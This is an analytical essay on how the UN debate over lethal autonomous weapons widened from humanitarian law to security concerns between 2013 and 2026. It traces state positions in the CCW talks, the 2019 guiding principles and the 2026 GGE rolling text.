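# How the autonomous weapons debate widened from humanitarian law to security, 2013–2025

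## What did the debate begin with in 2013, and was security already part of it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, adopted this widely used definition. The US Department of Defense accepted it, and so did Human Rights Watch, which wanted the weapons banned. Christof Heyns, a South African jurist, was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. He called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics", but diplomats later adopted the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). He reported that no country had yet fielded a robot with full lethal autonomy, though some existing weapons came close. The US Navy's Phalanx system automatically detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles, and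 Israel's Harpy searches for radar emitters and destroys them.

Governments first debated these weapons on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. By 15 November they had agreed to take up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with a mainly humanitarian purpose. Security came up at every stage in between, but rarely for more than a sentence, and the task governments set themselves in November did not mention it.

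### The law, the four concerns and the treaty

Two rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, matter most here. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target fighters but never civilians. Heyns gives the hard case of a machine having to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. Under the rule of proportionality, attackers must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage they hope to gain. For example, a commander who could kill a lone sniper only by destroying an inhabited apartment block would have to hold fire.

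Both rules cover how people fight during a conflict, but not whether the war should have started or who else will acquire the weapon afterwards. An autonomous weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier could still make the world more dangerous, and there are four separate claims about how.

*Arms racing* is the worry that one state's lead in speed or reach gives its rivals a reason to rush to build the same weapons before anyone understands them well. A *lower threshold for war* is the worry that governments risking no soldiers will face less resistance at home and so use force more readily. *Instability and escalation* could follow if opposing machines reacted to each other faster than people could step in, so that an error grew into a clash neither government chose. *Proliferation* is the weapons' spread by sale, copying, capture or hacking, eventually to terrorists and others who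 ignore the rules.

CCW is short for the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980). Its bans and restrictions are in attached protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them. The convention had 117 parties and five protocols in November 2013, according to *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013), a notice from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. One of the protocols banned blinding lasers before any army had used them.

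Adding a protocol is hard because in practice the parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody objects. A majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, can bring about a conference to consider a new protocol. Under Article 8 that conference "may agree" on new protocols, but the article sets no voting majority, and the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refer back to it. Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, described the result of consensus at one annual meeting, where Russia alone overrode the priorities of nearly everyone else.

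### Heyns's report

Heyns wrote for a human rights body and based his report on the right to life, which applies in peace as well as war. Humanitarian law was therefore only one of the frameworks he used. He also discussed the weapons' use by police and against demonstrators, and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what a robot does. He gave more weight to whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide to kill, which he called "an overriding consideration". The summary on his first page lists compliance with the law, accountability, and robots' power over life and death, but not security.

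Yet in the body of the report, Heyns discussed the decision to go to war (paragraphs 57–62) before the conduct of war. He argued that people are naturally reluctant to fight because they do not want to die, lose those they love, or kill. Robots distance a state's people from all three. The public may then lose interest and leave the use of force to officials as a financial or diplomatic matter, until armed conflict becomes normal. Heyns also disputed the common defence that machines are a cheaper alternative to "boots on the ground". If a public would not support a ground invasion, the real alternative to sending machines may be using no force at all.

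Some had argued that if the problem with autonomous weapons is that they make it easier to go to war, states should also give up drones, high-altitude precision bombing and anything else that protects their own soldiers, since these also weaken political restraints on the use of force. Heyns replied that reducing the risk to soldiers is different in kind from removing it. He doubted that a conflict in which one side faces no danger could still be called "war" rather than "one-sided killing".

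That is a fair point about what to call such a conflict, but it does not show that there would be more of them. Heyns also gave a reason to doubt that the risk disappears. In paragraph 87 he warned that the weapons could encourage reprisals and terrorism, because enemies who find no soldiers to shoot at may attack the civilians of the state that sent the machines. His other answer to the objection is stronger. He wrote that even if each conflict killed fewer people, the total could still go up. If deaths per conflict halved and the number of conflicts tripled, the toll would rise by half. Heyns had no figures to show whether conflicts would multiply like that.

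Heyns mentioned an arms race in only one sentence, in paragraph 33, to support a point about timing. He argued that little may be known about a new weapon's risks before somebody builds it, and that afterwards vested interests get in the way of control. A race between states that have the technology and states that lack it would, he added, complicate matters further. He treated this as a reason to pause early and did not examine how such a race would run.

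He was more specific about proliferation. He wrote that the first states to use the weapons would sell or transfer them, others would develop their own with varying respect for IHL, and groups outside state control might acquire them (88). Criminal cartels or private individuals could also intercept a state's machines by hacking them or feeding them false signals (98).

Of the four concerns, escalation between machines is the least developed. Heyns noted that robots often decide in nanoseconds, too fast for a supervisor to override them, that autonomous systems become less predictable when they interact, and that the algorithms of opposing forces might prove incompatible. But he never combined these points into an account of how machines could make a crisis worse. In his conclusions (109–110), he discussed "international stability and security" in broader terms, as a matter of permanent low-level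 conflict and an international legal system too weak to keep "a minimum world order".

His recommendations (113–126) only partly match this diagnosis. He wanted the Council to call for national moratoria on the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons until states agreed on an international framework. These are arms control terms, and they cover much more than use, the focus of IHL. Halting production would slow an arms race and halting transfers would slow the weapons' spread, whatever reasons states gave for doing so.

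The expert panel Heyns proposed had a narrower brief. It would have a year to evaluate the "legal, ethical and policy issues", judge whether existing legal frameworks were adequate and propose a new one. Its members were to include people from diplomacy and conflict management, and "policy" could have included security, but Heyns did not specifically ask the panel about arms racing, stability or terrorists. His advice to states was also mostly legal. He asked them to commit to humanitarian and human rights law and to be open about how they review new weapons.

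### The Council debate of 30 May 2013

About two dozen states responded to this part of the report. Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’*, collected their statements verbatim for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Sorted by the four concerns, they look like this:

| Concern | Where Heyns raised it | Governments that took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Arms racing | 33 | Argentina |
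| Lower threshold for war | 57–62 | Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Pakistan; Egypt in passing |
| Instability and escalation | 41–42, 88, 109–110 | Cuba, Indonesia and Russia, in general terms |
| Proliferation | 88, 98 | Brazil, Egypt, Sierra Leone |

Argentina, speaking for the 33 countries of the Latin American and Caribbean group, was the only government to mention an arms race, which it feared would divide states and weaken international law. It also repeated Heyns's warning about reprisals and terrorism. Egypt worried about "terrorist and organized crime networks", and Sierra Leone about robots falling "into the wrong hands". No government described machines escalating a crisis between states.

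Pakistan made the fullest argument about the threshold for going to war. Its delegate said that cheaper war would be more frequent, and that developing countries would suffer most because they had borne the brunt of wars since the end of the Cold War. Pakistan therefore wanted to go beyond moratoria to a ban modelled on the blinding-laser protocol.

Other states kept to law and ethics. Algeria, Mexico, Morocco and Switzerland spoke about the right to life, compliance or responsibility, and Austria asked whether ethical guidelines would help. Germany also spoke mostly about law and ethics, but it wanted states to report unmanned systems to the UN's register of conventional arms. France mentioned "strategic" questions without saying which. China listed international peace and arms control among the fields involved, and asked for further study.

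The harms a government raised were a poor guide to whether it wanted new rules. Russia warned of damage to the international legal order but proposed no restrictions, while Mexico focused on the right to life and wanted limits on highly lethal arms. Only the United Kingdom opposed new law, saying existing law was sufficient and declining to support a ban. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), a summary by the British campaign group Article 36, attributes much the same view to the European Union. In the transcript, however, the EU's delegate said only that international humanitarian law governs the weapons, not that it was sufficient.

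States also discussed where the debate should continue. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Austria all thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong place, or at least not the natural one. The EU suggested the UN's "arms control fora". The United States wanted a forum with a "primary focus on international humanitarian law issues", and wanted states that had such systems, or were considering them, to take part. France and Brazil suggested the CCW, though Brazil thought the Council should also keep examining the subject.

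### The move to the CCW

In the summer of 2013, the issue could also be raised at the UN as a question of security. In June, Brehm (2013), in *Article 36 briefing to UN Secretary General’s Advisory Board on Disarmament*, presented the campaign's case to the Secretary-General's advisers under an agenda item on the "disarmament and security implications" of new technology. In July, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported, the board urged the UN to address the implications for international peace and security. The board recommended a study first. According to the text the United Nations published, the Secretary-General should then promote work either in an existing forum such as the CCW or in a new intergovernmental dialogue on possible disarmament measures.

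Governments chose the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as the forum for the debate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013) records their October statements to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The United States repeated its condition that discussions focus on international humanitarian law, added "if the mandate is right", and named the CCW as the forum. Pakistan was also willing to use the CCW, and it warned the states that owned such weapons that the technology would spread and leave them vulnerable too.

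France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who chaired the CCW's annual meeting, proposed a draft mandate on 11 November. Gandenberger (2013) reports in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* that Cuba wanted to delete the reference to "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, without success. India asked for a limiting phrase and got it. On 15 November, the parties adopted a mandate for an informal meeting of experts to discuss emerging technologies "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention", as worded in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

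Those words tilted the talks towards humanitarian questions. The convention's full title refers to weapons that are excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects, and Article 1 confines it to armed conflict. India took a similar view. In *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma*, Varma (2013) described the convention as an instrument of international humanitarian law that balances humanitarian concerns against military necessity, and asked for a discussion of "technical, legal, policy and humanitarian aspects". A delegation that did not want to discuss arms races could now argue that the subject belonged in another forum.

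The CCW's preamble addresses security. In it, the parties recall the duty to refrain from "the threat or use of force" and state their wish to contribute to "the ending of the arms race" and to help end the production, stockpiling and proliferation of the weapons concerned. Preambles create no obligations, but they help establish a treaty's purpose. The debate's move to the CCW arguably sidelined human rights more than security. As Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* points out, human rights law also covers peacetime policing, where it limits lethal force more strictly than IHL does, and the CCW does not cover such policing.

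The word "lethal" may have fit security concerns as poorly as India's phrase did. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and lawyers, objected to it in a written submission to the November meeting. ICRAC argued that weapons that attack only equipment could still be destabilising, particularly if they "interacted with each other in unexpected ways". No government had raised this worry about escalation in May. The parties kept "lethal" in the mandate.

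In a statement after the first expert meeting in 2014, the Permanent Mission of India asked for the talks to cover how the spread of these weapons would affect international security. It invoked the convention's "objectives and purposes" in the next sentence, so India did not treat its own phrase as ruling out a discussion of security.

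## How did security concerns enter the Geneva talks between 2014 and 2019?

The parties to the CCW held three informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all interested states, which first met in November 2017. Security was a question under military operations in 2014 and had its own session in 2015. In 2016 it appeared in a text that every government present accepted. But of the four security concerns that governments agreed to discuss in 2016, only proliferation appears by name in the principles they endorsed in 2019.

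At the informal meetings, invited specialists gave talks and delegates responded. The chair then wrote a report on his own responsibility, which did not commit any government. Much of what is known about who said what comes from Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, who worked from posted statements and notes taken by campaigners in the room.

### 2014: one question under military operations

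The United Nations programme *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2014) had sessions on technology, ethics and sociology, law, and operational and military aspects. No session was specifically about security, but the organisers listed the weapons' impact on "international security and stability" as a question under military aspects. Under law, they asked about *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when a state may use force.

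Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy addressed the *jus ad bellum* question and mostly dismissed the concern behind it. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), he accepted that autonomous weapons could lower the attacker's risk, but said any other means of warfare could too. He denied that they would escalate conflict, since states must settle disputes peacefully, obey humanitarian law and review new weapons. He also thought leaders were unlikely to delegate a decision as delicate as the use of force.

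That last point is a good answer to the fear that a machine will declare war, but it does not address Heyns's worry that human leaders will find it easier to go to war. A legal duty to keep the peace is also weak evidence of how often states will keep it. India replied in the discussion that states would become more inclined to use force, because only a few would have the military advantage and it made no sense to assume that they would leave it unused.

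States raised the risk of an arms race in discussions of both law and military operations. Belarus warned of a race "with unpredictable consequences" and joked that if existing humanitarian law were enough, states might as well disband the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body for negotiating arms control treaties. Rules on how to use a weapon do not settle whether states should build it. Pakistan called the weapons "highly destabilizing" and said that countermeasures could include nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. This was more specific than governments' general warnings about stability in 2013, because it described how one side's autonomous weapons could make the other side more dangerous.

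Delegates said less about proliferation. India asked the meeting to consider it during the session on humanitarian law, and Sierra Leone asked what safeguards would keep the weapons out of the wrong hands.

The military speakers disagreed about how urgent these concerns were. Mark Hagerott of the US Naval Academy expected swarms of machines that fight without human control, and proposed arms control limits on their numbers and on devices smaller than a person. Lieutenant Colonel Olivier Madiot of the French armed forces said that nobody was planning to deploy fully autonomous weapons, and he doubted that armies would have much use for them. The chair, France's Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, reported that some states thought the weapons could upset strategic balances, while others did not expect them to become a reality because armed forces need to keep humans in control.

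### 2015: a session of its own

Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the next two meetings, gave security half a day in April 2015, in a block called "overarching issues" that also included human rights and ethics. UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015) lists "questions on general security" among the subjects the meeting examined. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), the security session was meant to cover national, regional and international security, proliferation and arms races.

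Three academics spoke and nine states responded, mostly with questions. Iraq's delegate made the most concrete contribution, saying that Islamic State forces had bought armed drones on the black market and asking how anyone could keep autonomous weapons from terrorists. Jordan supported Iraq, and Sierra Leone also raised the issue of terrorists. The drones were not autonomous weapons, so Iraq's example showed only that armed groups could get a related technology. But it came from a war then under way, and nobody had a comparable example of an arms race or escalation.

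Pakistan repeated that the weapons would encourage states to go to war. Greece asked who would be accountable for an attack that was hard to trace. This question matters for stability as well as for law, because a government that cannot identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong party. Russia objected to the direction of the session and reminded delegates that they had agreed the year before not to discuss drones.

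Speakers also raised security concerns outside the security session. China said in the opening debate that the weapons might upset the international strategic balance and affect arms control. In the discussion of human rights, it said that developing countries would not have the weapons and would become their victims. In the session on law, ICRAC complained that the speakers had ignored the rules on going to war. It warned that arms races, software errors or unexpected interactions between complex systems could cause wars that nobody had good reason to fight. If machines could start attacks at high speed, humans might find it hard to stop them.

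In 2015 security was an official topic, but there was still no agreed text on it, and Biontino's 27-page report was his own. Agreed text became possible in November 2015, when the CCW's annual meeting decided that the next expert meeting "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

### 2016: two sessions and very few replies

Biontino doubled the time given to security in 2016. The session on the afternoon of Thursday 14 April covered regional and global destabilisation. The Friday morning session covered proliferation, including to terrorists and other non-state actors, as well as the weapons' military value and operational risks. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) briefly summarises all eight talks.

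Jayantha Dhanapala of Pugwash, an association of scientists concerned with disarmament, argued that past prohibitions had prevented arms races and improved security. Vadim Kozyulin, a speaker from Russia, expected autonomous weapons to bring arms races and higher military spending. He said that lost communications, jamming, interception, design faults or hacking could make the weapons fail or turn against their owners. Denise Garcia, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warned of proliferation and weaker restraint in the use of force. She thought the weapons would also damage the norms that states had built through humanitarian disarmament, meaning agreements that restrict weapons to protect civilians.

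Eneken Tikk-Ringas, from Estonia, discussed the tactical and strategic advantages that states could expect from autonomous weapons, and noted that advanced capabilities are important to military deterrence. This makes Dhanapala's argument harder to apply, because states will be slower to give up a weapon they think deters their enemies than one they have little use for. It also helps explain why an arms race might start, since each side's deterrent can look like a threat to the other.

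On Friday, John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research spoke about "unintentional risks and system accidents". A system accident is a failure that arises from the way the parts of a complex system interact, even when no part is badly made. Borrie also discussed arms races and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. Collin Koh, from Singapore, was less worried about their spread at sea, because he found that autonomous systems cost too much for most countries in the maritime Asia-Pacific. His finding is compatible with Iraq's warning of the year before, because an autonomous warship costs far more than a small armed drone.

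The other two speakers addressed topics closer to the week's main subject. Jai Galliott, from Australia, argued that humans can keep meaningful control without taking part in the decision to use lethal force, as long as designers and engineers can be held accountable. Katrine Nørgaard, from Denmark, recommended managing the risks through cooperation between people and machines, with attention to how armed forces work in practice.

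Governments said little in reply. On Thursday only China and Pakistan spoke. China asked a question, and Pakistan asked whether the CCW was giving security enough attention and whether discussions in the General Assembly or the Conference on Disarmament would help. On Friday, Canada asked whether it mattered if the weapons operated in the air, on land or at sea, and China asked who would be responsible for faulty systems. India gave the only substantive answer that morning, saying it saw a "high predisposition towards escalation" if evenly matched opponents used the weapons against each other.

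Four states spoke in the two sessions on security, compared with nine in the single session of 2015. By contrast, 22 states spoke in one session on the legal review of new weapons on Wednesday, and 15 spoke about human rights and ethics on Thursday morning. Delegates may have been busy, since they negotiated the recommendations during the lunch breaks on Thursday and Friday. Still, security was hardly central to the meeting. Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), a summary of the week by two participants, begins with definitions, human control and accountability.

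### The recommendations of April 2016

Late on Friday afternoon the meeting agreed by consensus on the fourth draft of its recommendations, later issued as document CCW/CONF.V/2. They proposed a GGE, which would identify the characteristics of autonomous weapons, work out a definition and consider how international law applied. The topics for it to consider, as Wareham lists them, were:

- whether the weapons could comply with humanitarian law
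- ethics and morality
- stability and security, both regional and global
- whether armed conflicts would start more easily
- the danger of an arms race
- proliferation, "including to and by" non-state actors
- cyber risks connected with the weapons

The recommendations list all four security concerns as separate items, and no government blocked them. China said it was dissatisfied with the text but could live with it. Russia thought more formal talks were premature and stressed that the recommendations did not prejudge what the parties would decide in December.

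The half-day on security in 2015 probably did at least as much to get security onto the list as the two sessions in 2016, which took up a full day. Biontino handed out his first draft on Tuesday, two days before the first of those sessions, and said that its elements came from the 2015 meeting and from Monday's general debate, though delegates may have added items later in the week.

The list also committed governments to discussion alone, so a state could agree to discuss the risk of an arms race while believing that there was none. The group's task was only to "explore and agree on" possible recommendations on options, wording that Acheson (2016) criticised as weak in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*. The topics were not equal in rank either, since the Arms Control Association reported that the group would start with a working definition and the application of international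 law. The group was to report on its progress in late 2017.

### How the December decision tied the GGE to the list

The CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the GGE on 16 December 2016. Decision 1 in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gave the group ten days of meetings the following year, told it to keep to the April recommendations, and required its report to be "consistent with those recommendations". The decision included arms races and the threshold for war only by this reference to the recommendations, without listing the topics itself. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote at the time, in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016), that the group was expected to explore the topics on the April list.

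The instruction was binding only in a procedural sense. A delegation that wanted to discuss arms races could cite it if anyone called the subject out of order, but it did not reserve time for the subject or require the group, which worked by consensus, to reach a conclusion on it.

In the same decision, the parties also kept the older reference to "the objectives and purposes of the Convention". Elsewhere in the document, they described the CCW as "a major instrument of international humanitarian law". Delegates could therefore cite the mandate whether they wanted a narrow discussion or a wide one.

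The parties kept the link when they renewed the group for 2018. Its new mandate, reproduced in the group's report for that year, was to work in accordance with the 2016 decision and "consistent with CCW/CONF.V/2".

### 2017: the first session of the GGE

The Review Conference had planned two weeks of meetings for the group's first year, 2017. The first was to be held in April or August, with the April date conditional on funding, and the second in November. Only the November week took place.

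Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts. The group discussed technology, military, legal and ethical issues, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. These headings were close to those of 2014. Security had its own session in 2015 and 2016 but not at this meeting, though delegates could still raise it under military effects. Arms racing and the threshold for war were not among the headings, even though the mandate covered both. The group concluded that humanitarian law applies to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones, and that states remain responsible for the new weapons they deploy in armed conflict.

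Security returned to the agenda in 2018 and 2019, in an item on possible options for addressing the "humanitarian and international security challenges" of the technology. The title gave security the same standing as humanitarian concerns, but the item covered options for a response and did not include a separate examination of arms racing or escalation.

### The guiding principles of 2018 and 2019

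In August 2018 the GGE agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". A year later it added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, and in November 2019 the CCW parties endorsed them all. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), a separate paper, covers the points that delegates discussed but did not settle. It gives the chair's view and is not binding.

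The principle on terrorists and proliferation was in the 2018 draft, as (e). It became (f) in 2019 because the new principle came before it, and the parties left its wording alone. Set beside the list from April 2016, the result is thin:

| Concern | Recommendations of April 2016 | Guiding principles of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms racing | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Lower threshold for war | Listed | Not mentioned; the introduction cites the UN Charter, which limits the use of force |
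| Instability and escalation | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Proliferation | Listed, "including to and by" non-state actors | Principle (f), which names terrorist groups |

Under principle (f), states "developing or acquiring" new weapons based on this technology should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups and the risk of proliferation". The principle does not mention selling or transferring the weapons, although Heyns had warned about both. It also does not set a level of risk at which a state should hold back, so a government could consider the danger, improve physical security and still go ahead.

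One reason this concern got through when the others did not may be that it required little of the states with the most advanced forces, which want to keep their weapons away from terrorists anyway. The subject was also familiar. In the same 2016 document that created the GGE, the parties had declared themselves "deeply concerned" about improvised bombs and their use in terrorist attacks. A principle on arms racing would have been more awkward because it would have raised the question of whether the leading states should slow down.

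The principles on law are firmer than (f). Under (a), humanitarian law "continues to apply fully" to all weapons systems. Under (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and under (e), states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. None of the eleven principles is itself binding, but these restate or rely on duties that states already have. Principle (f) uses the verb "should", and the parties cited no existing obligation on proliferation to support it.

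Principle (g) could address some of the missing security concerns. It calls for risk assessments and mitigation measures in the design, development, testing and deployment of new weapons. A conscientious military might well assess how its system would behave when it met an opponent's. But one state's assessment of its own weapon is poorly suited to preventing an arms race, because governments may each act sensibly and still leave everyone less safe.

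In the last principle, (k), the parties called the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the issue, within the convention's objectives and purposes, and described the convention as seeking a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. They did not repeat the wish in the convention's preamble to help end the arms race. But by writing "an" rather than "the" appropriate framework, they left governments free to discuss arms races elsewhere. The recommendations of April 2016 had likewise called for the talks to continue "while not prejudging discussions in other fora".

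## Who resisted a wider scope, and what became of security in the draft rules?

Governments argued far more about whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding than about whether the talks should cover arms racing or escalation. In 2026 Russia and the United States resisted a treaty, and Russia, India and others opposed moving the issue out of the CCW. Neither position was an objection to discussing security, and no government seems to have objected to that outright. The GGE still included little about security in the rules it agreed in September 2026, apparently because few states pressed for it.

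### Who resisted what

The fullest recent record of national positions is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held in September 2026, days after the GGE finished its work. Twenty-six states spoke about autonomous weapons. Most praised the CCW as the right forum, but they disagreed about whether to negotiate a treaty there.

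States came closest to objecting to security as a subject in earlier years, when the United States asked for a focus on humanitarian law in 2013 and Russia complained about drones in 2015. At the 2026 meeting, Russia objected to other subjects. It doubted that the use of explosive weapons in populated areas fell within the convention's mandate, and it saw no direct connection between gender and the convention's purposes. It made no such complaint about arms races, though nobody had proposed discussing them separately.

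In the table, "no objection" means that the state raised none in the debates described so far or in September 2026.

| State | Security as a subject | Leaving the CCW | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No objection; asked for a focus on humanitarian law (2013) | Prefers the CCW | Proposed a non-binding code of conduct (2021); opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty (November 2026) |
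| Russia | Objected only to discussing drones (2015) | Opposed | Opposed |
| India | Raised proliferation (2014) and escalation (2016) | Opposed to parallel rules | Wants more deliberation first (2026) |
| Israel | No objection | Prefers the CCW | Stressed that the agreed elements do not prejudge legal form (2026) |
| United Kingdom | No objection | Prefers the CCW | Opposed new law (2013); took no position on legal force (September 2026) |
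| China | Raised the strategic balance (2015) | Wants rules developed in the CCW | Uncommitted (September 2026) |
| Pakistan | Raised the threshold for war (2013) and destabilisation (2014) | Asked whether other forums would help (2016) | Wanted a ban (2013); backed a call for negotiations (2025) |
| Egypt | Raised proliferation (2013) | Did not speak (September 2026) | Did not speak (September 2026) |
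| Austria | Cited the effect on peace and security (2026) | Wants a CCW protocol, but also works through the General Assembly | In favour |
| Brazil | Raised the threshold for war and proliferation (2013) | Prefers the CCW, but not indefinitely | In favour |

The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of the CCW's annual meeting records that Egypt has signed the convention but is not a party, which means it cannot block a decision. The report also lists Pakistan among 44 backers of a joint paper from Brazil and four other states. The paper appears to be a statement that Brazil had first read out two months earlier. On that earlier occasion, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate within the CCW, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

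States with similar security concerns can disagree about a treaty. India and Pakistan both warned that autonomous weapons could destabilise relations between states, but Pakistan wants negotiations and India wants the GGE to keep deliberating. A state can also support a treaty without wanting to move the talks out of the CCW. South Africa asked for a clear mandate to negotiate and cautioned against such a move in the same speech.

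India also told the meeting that states "inhabit different security realities", making security a reason for caution about rules. A government that fears its neighbours may want these weapons for its own protection, even if it agrees that everyone would be safer without them. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) cites Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on such issues, which lists India with the United States, Russia and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. In its own statement, India took a milder position, asking for enough time and warning against stigmatising new technology.

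### The arguments for keeping to humanitarian law

The simplest argument against a wider scope is that the CCW is a humanitarian treaty. The United Kingdom called it "a key instrument of international humanitarian law" in September 2026 and wanted the talks grounded in that law. This is a good reason to spend most of the time on the conduct of war, but it doesn't rule out discussing arms racing, because the parties agreed by consensus in 2016 to put it on the GGE's list of topics.

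Russia's main argument was about precision. It said that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could significantly reduce the kind of harm humanitarian law is meant to prevent. If that is true, it would answer the fear that machines will hit the wrong people, but not the security concerns, including Heyns's worry that conflicts would multiply. Precision might even make a crisis worse, because if one side's machines could reliably find the other's missile launchers and radars, the other side would have more reason to fire first.

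A better argument is that rivals should deal with stability through arms control agreements, which usually depend on limits that each side can count and check. A convention with 128 parties, many of which lack advanced autonomous weapons, is an awkward place for two or three military powers to bargain over numbers. Singapore made the related point that a legally binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out.

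But the major powers are already in the CCW, and India and Japan both gave that as a reason to keep the talks there. A government cannot easily argue that stability should be discussed in another forum while opposing any discussion of the weapons outside the CCW. Russia said in September that taking the issue elsewhere would be "counterproductive". If other states accept that, the CCW is the only place left to raise arms racing.

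Finally, a wider scope could delay agreement, because under consensus every added subject gives some state another reason to refuse. No state made this argument about security in September, but it is probably the strongest of the four. The GGE spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on a text that was mostly about humanitarian law, and still lost large parts of it in the last week. Provisions on how many machines a state may own, or on how rivals should inspect each other, would surely have fared worse. But keeping to humanitarian law did not bring a quick treaty. The holdouts objected to binding rules and restrictions, and would have objected to them in a text of any scope.

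### Why the Red Cross and the campaigners asked for so little on security

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of humanitarian law, also kept its proposals narrow. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the last session, it asked for two additions to the draft. One was a ban on developing and using autonomous weapons that target people. The other would have limited the remaining weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

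In the paper, the ICRC gives security as one reason for the first proposal, warning that anti-personnel weapons could spread beyond armed conflict and that criminals or terrorists might use them. A ban on development would help prevent this, because weapons that are never built cannot be stolen or sold. The second proposal would do much less for security. Attacking tanks and warships is safer for civilians, since civilian vehicles are unlikely to be mistaken for them. But between two nuclear-armed states, an autonomous attack on missiles or radars may be among the most dangerous mistakes a machine could make.

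The paper does not explain why the ICRC left stability out, but the organization's mandate is to promote humanitarian law. The ICRC was also trying to save the existing draft text, which it urged states to preserve as a baseline and called a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The campaigners had a similar aim in 2026. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition formerly known as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. A new demand about arms racing would have risked that support. Campaigners were still interested in security, which ICRAC and others had raised repeatedly since 2013, but by 2026 their immediate task was to get negotiations started on any terms.

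### From the 2021 deadlock to the rolling text

Supporters of a treaty had already failed once to get a mandate to negotiate binding rules, at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Many states wanted the mandate, but the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The parties agreed only that the GGE should meet for ten more days in 2022 to work on possible measures.

In November 2023, states gave the group a more definite task. According to the decision quoted in the United Nations report, the group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025" and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. States that wanted a treaty and states that did not could both accept this because an "instrument" might be either a protocol or a political declaration.

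The 2023 mandate still required the group to follow the April 2016 recommendations, so a delegation could have proposed a clause on any of the four security concerns. But the mandate also kept the reference to the convention's objectives and purpose, called for legal, military and technological expertise, and did not mention arms control.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft of the elements, known as the rolling text, in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he called the text his "best guess" and said that agreeing on a legally binding instrument would go beyond the mandate.

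The group missed the preferred date of 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any delegation could therefore object at the end to a paragraph it had not challenged for two years. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned in March 2026 against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

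### What survived on 4 September 2026

Much of what Belgium feared then happened. The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Stop Killer Robots' director accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

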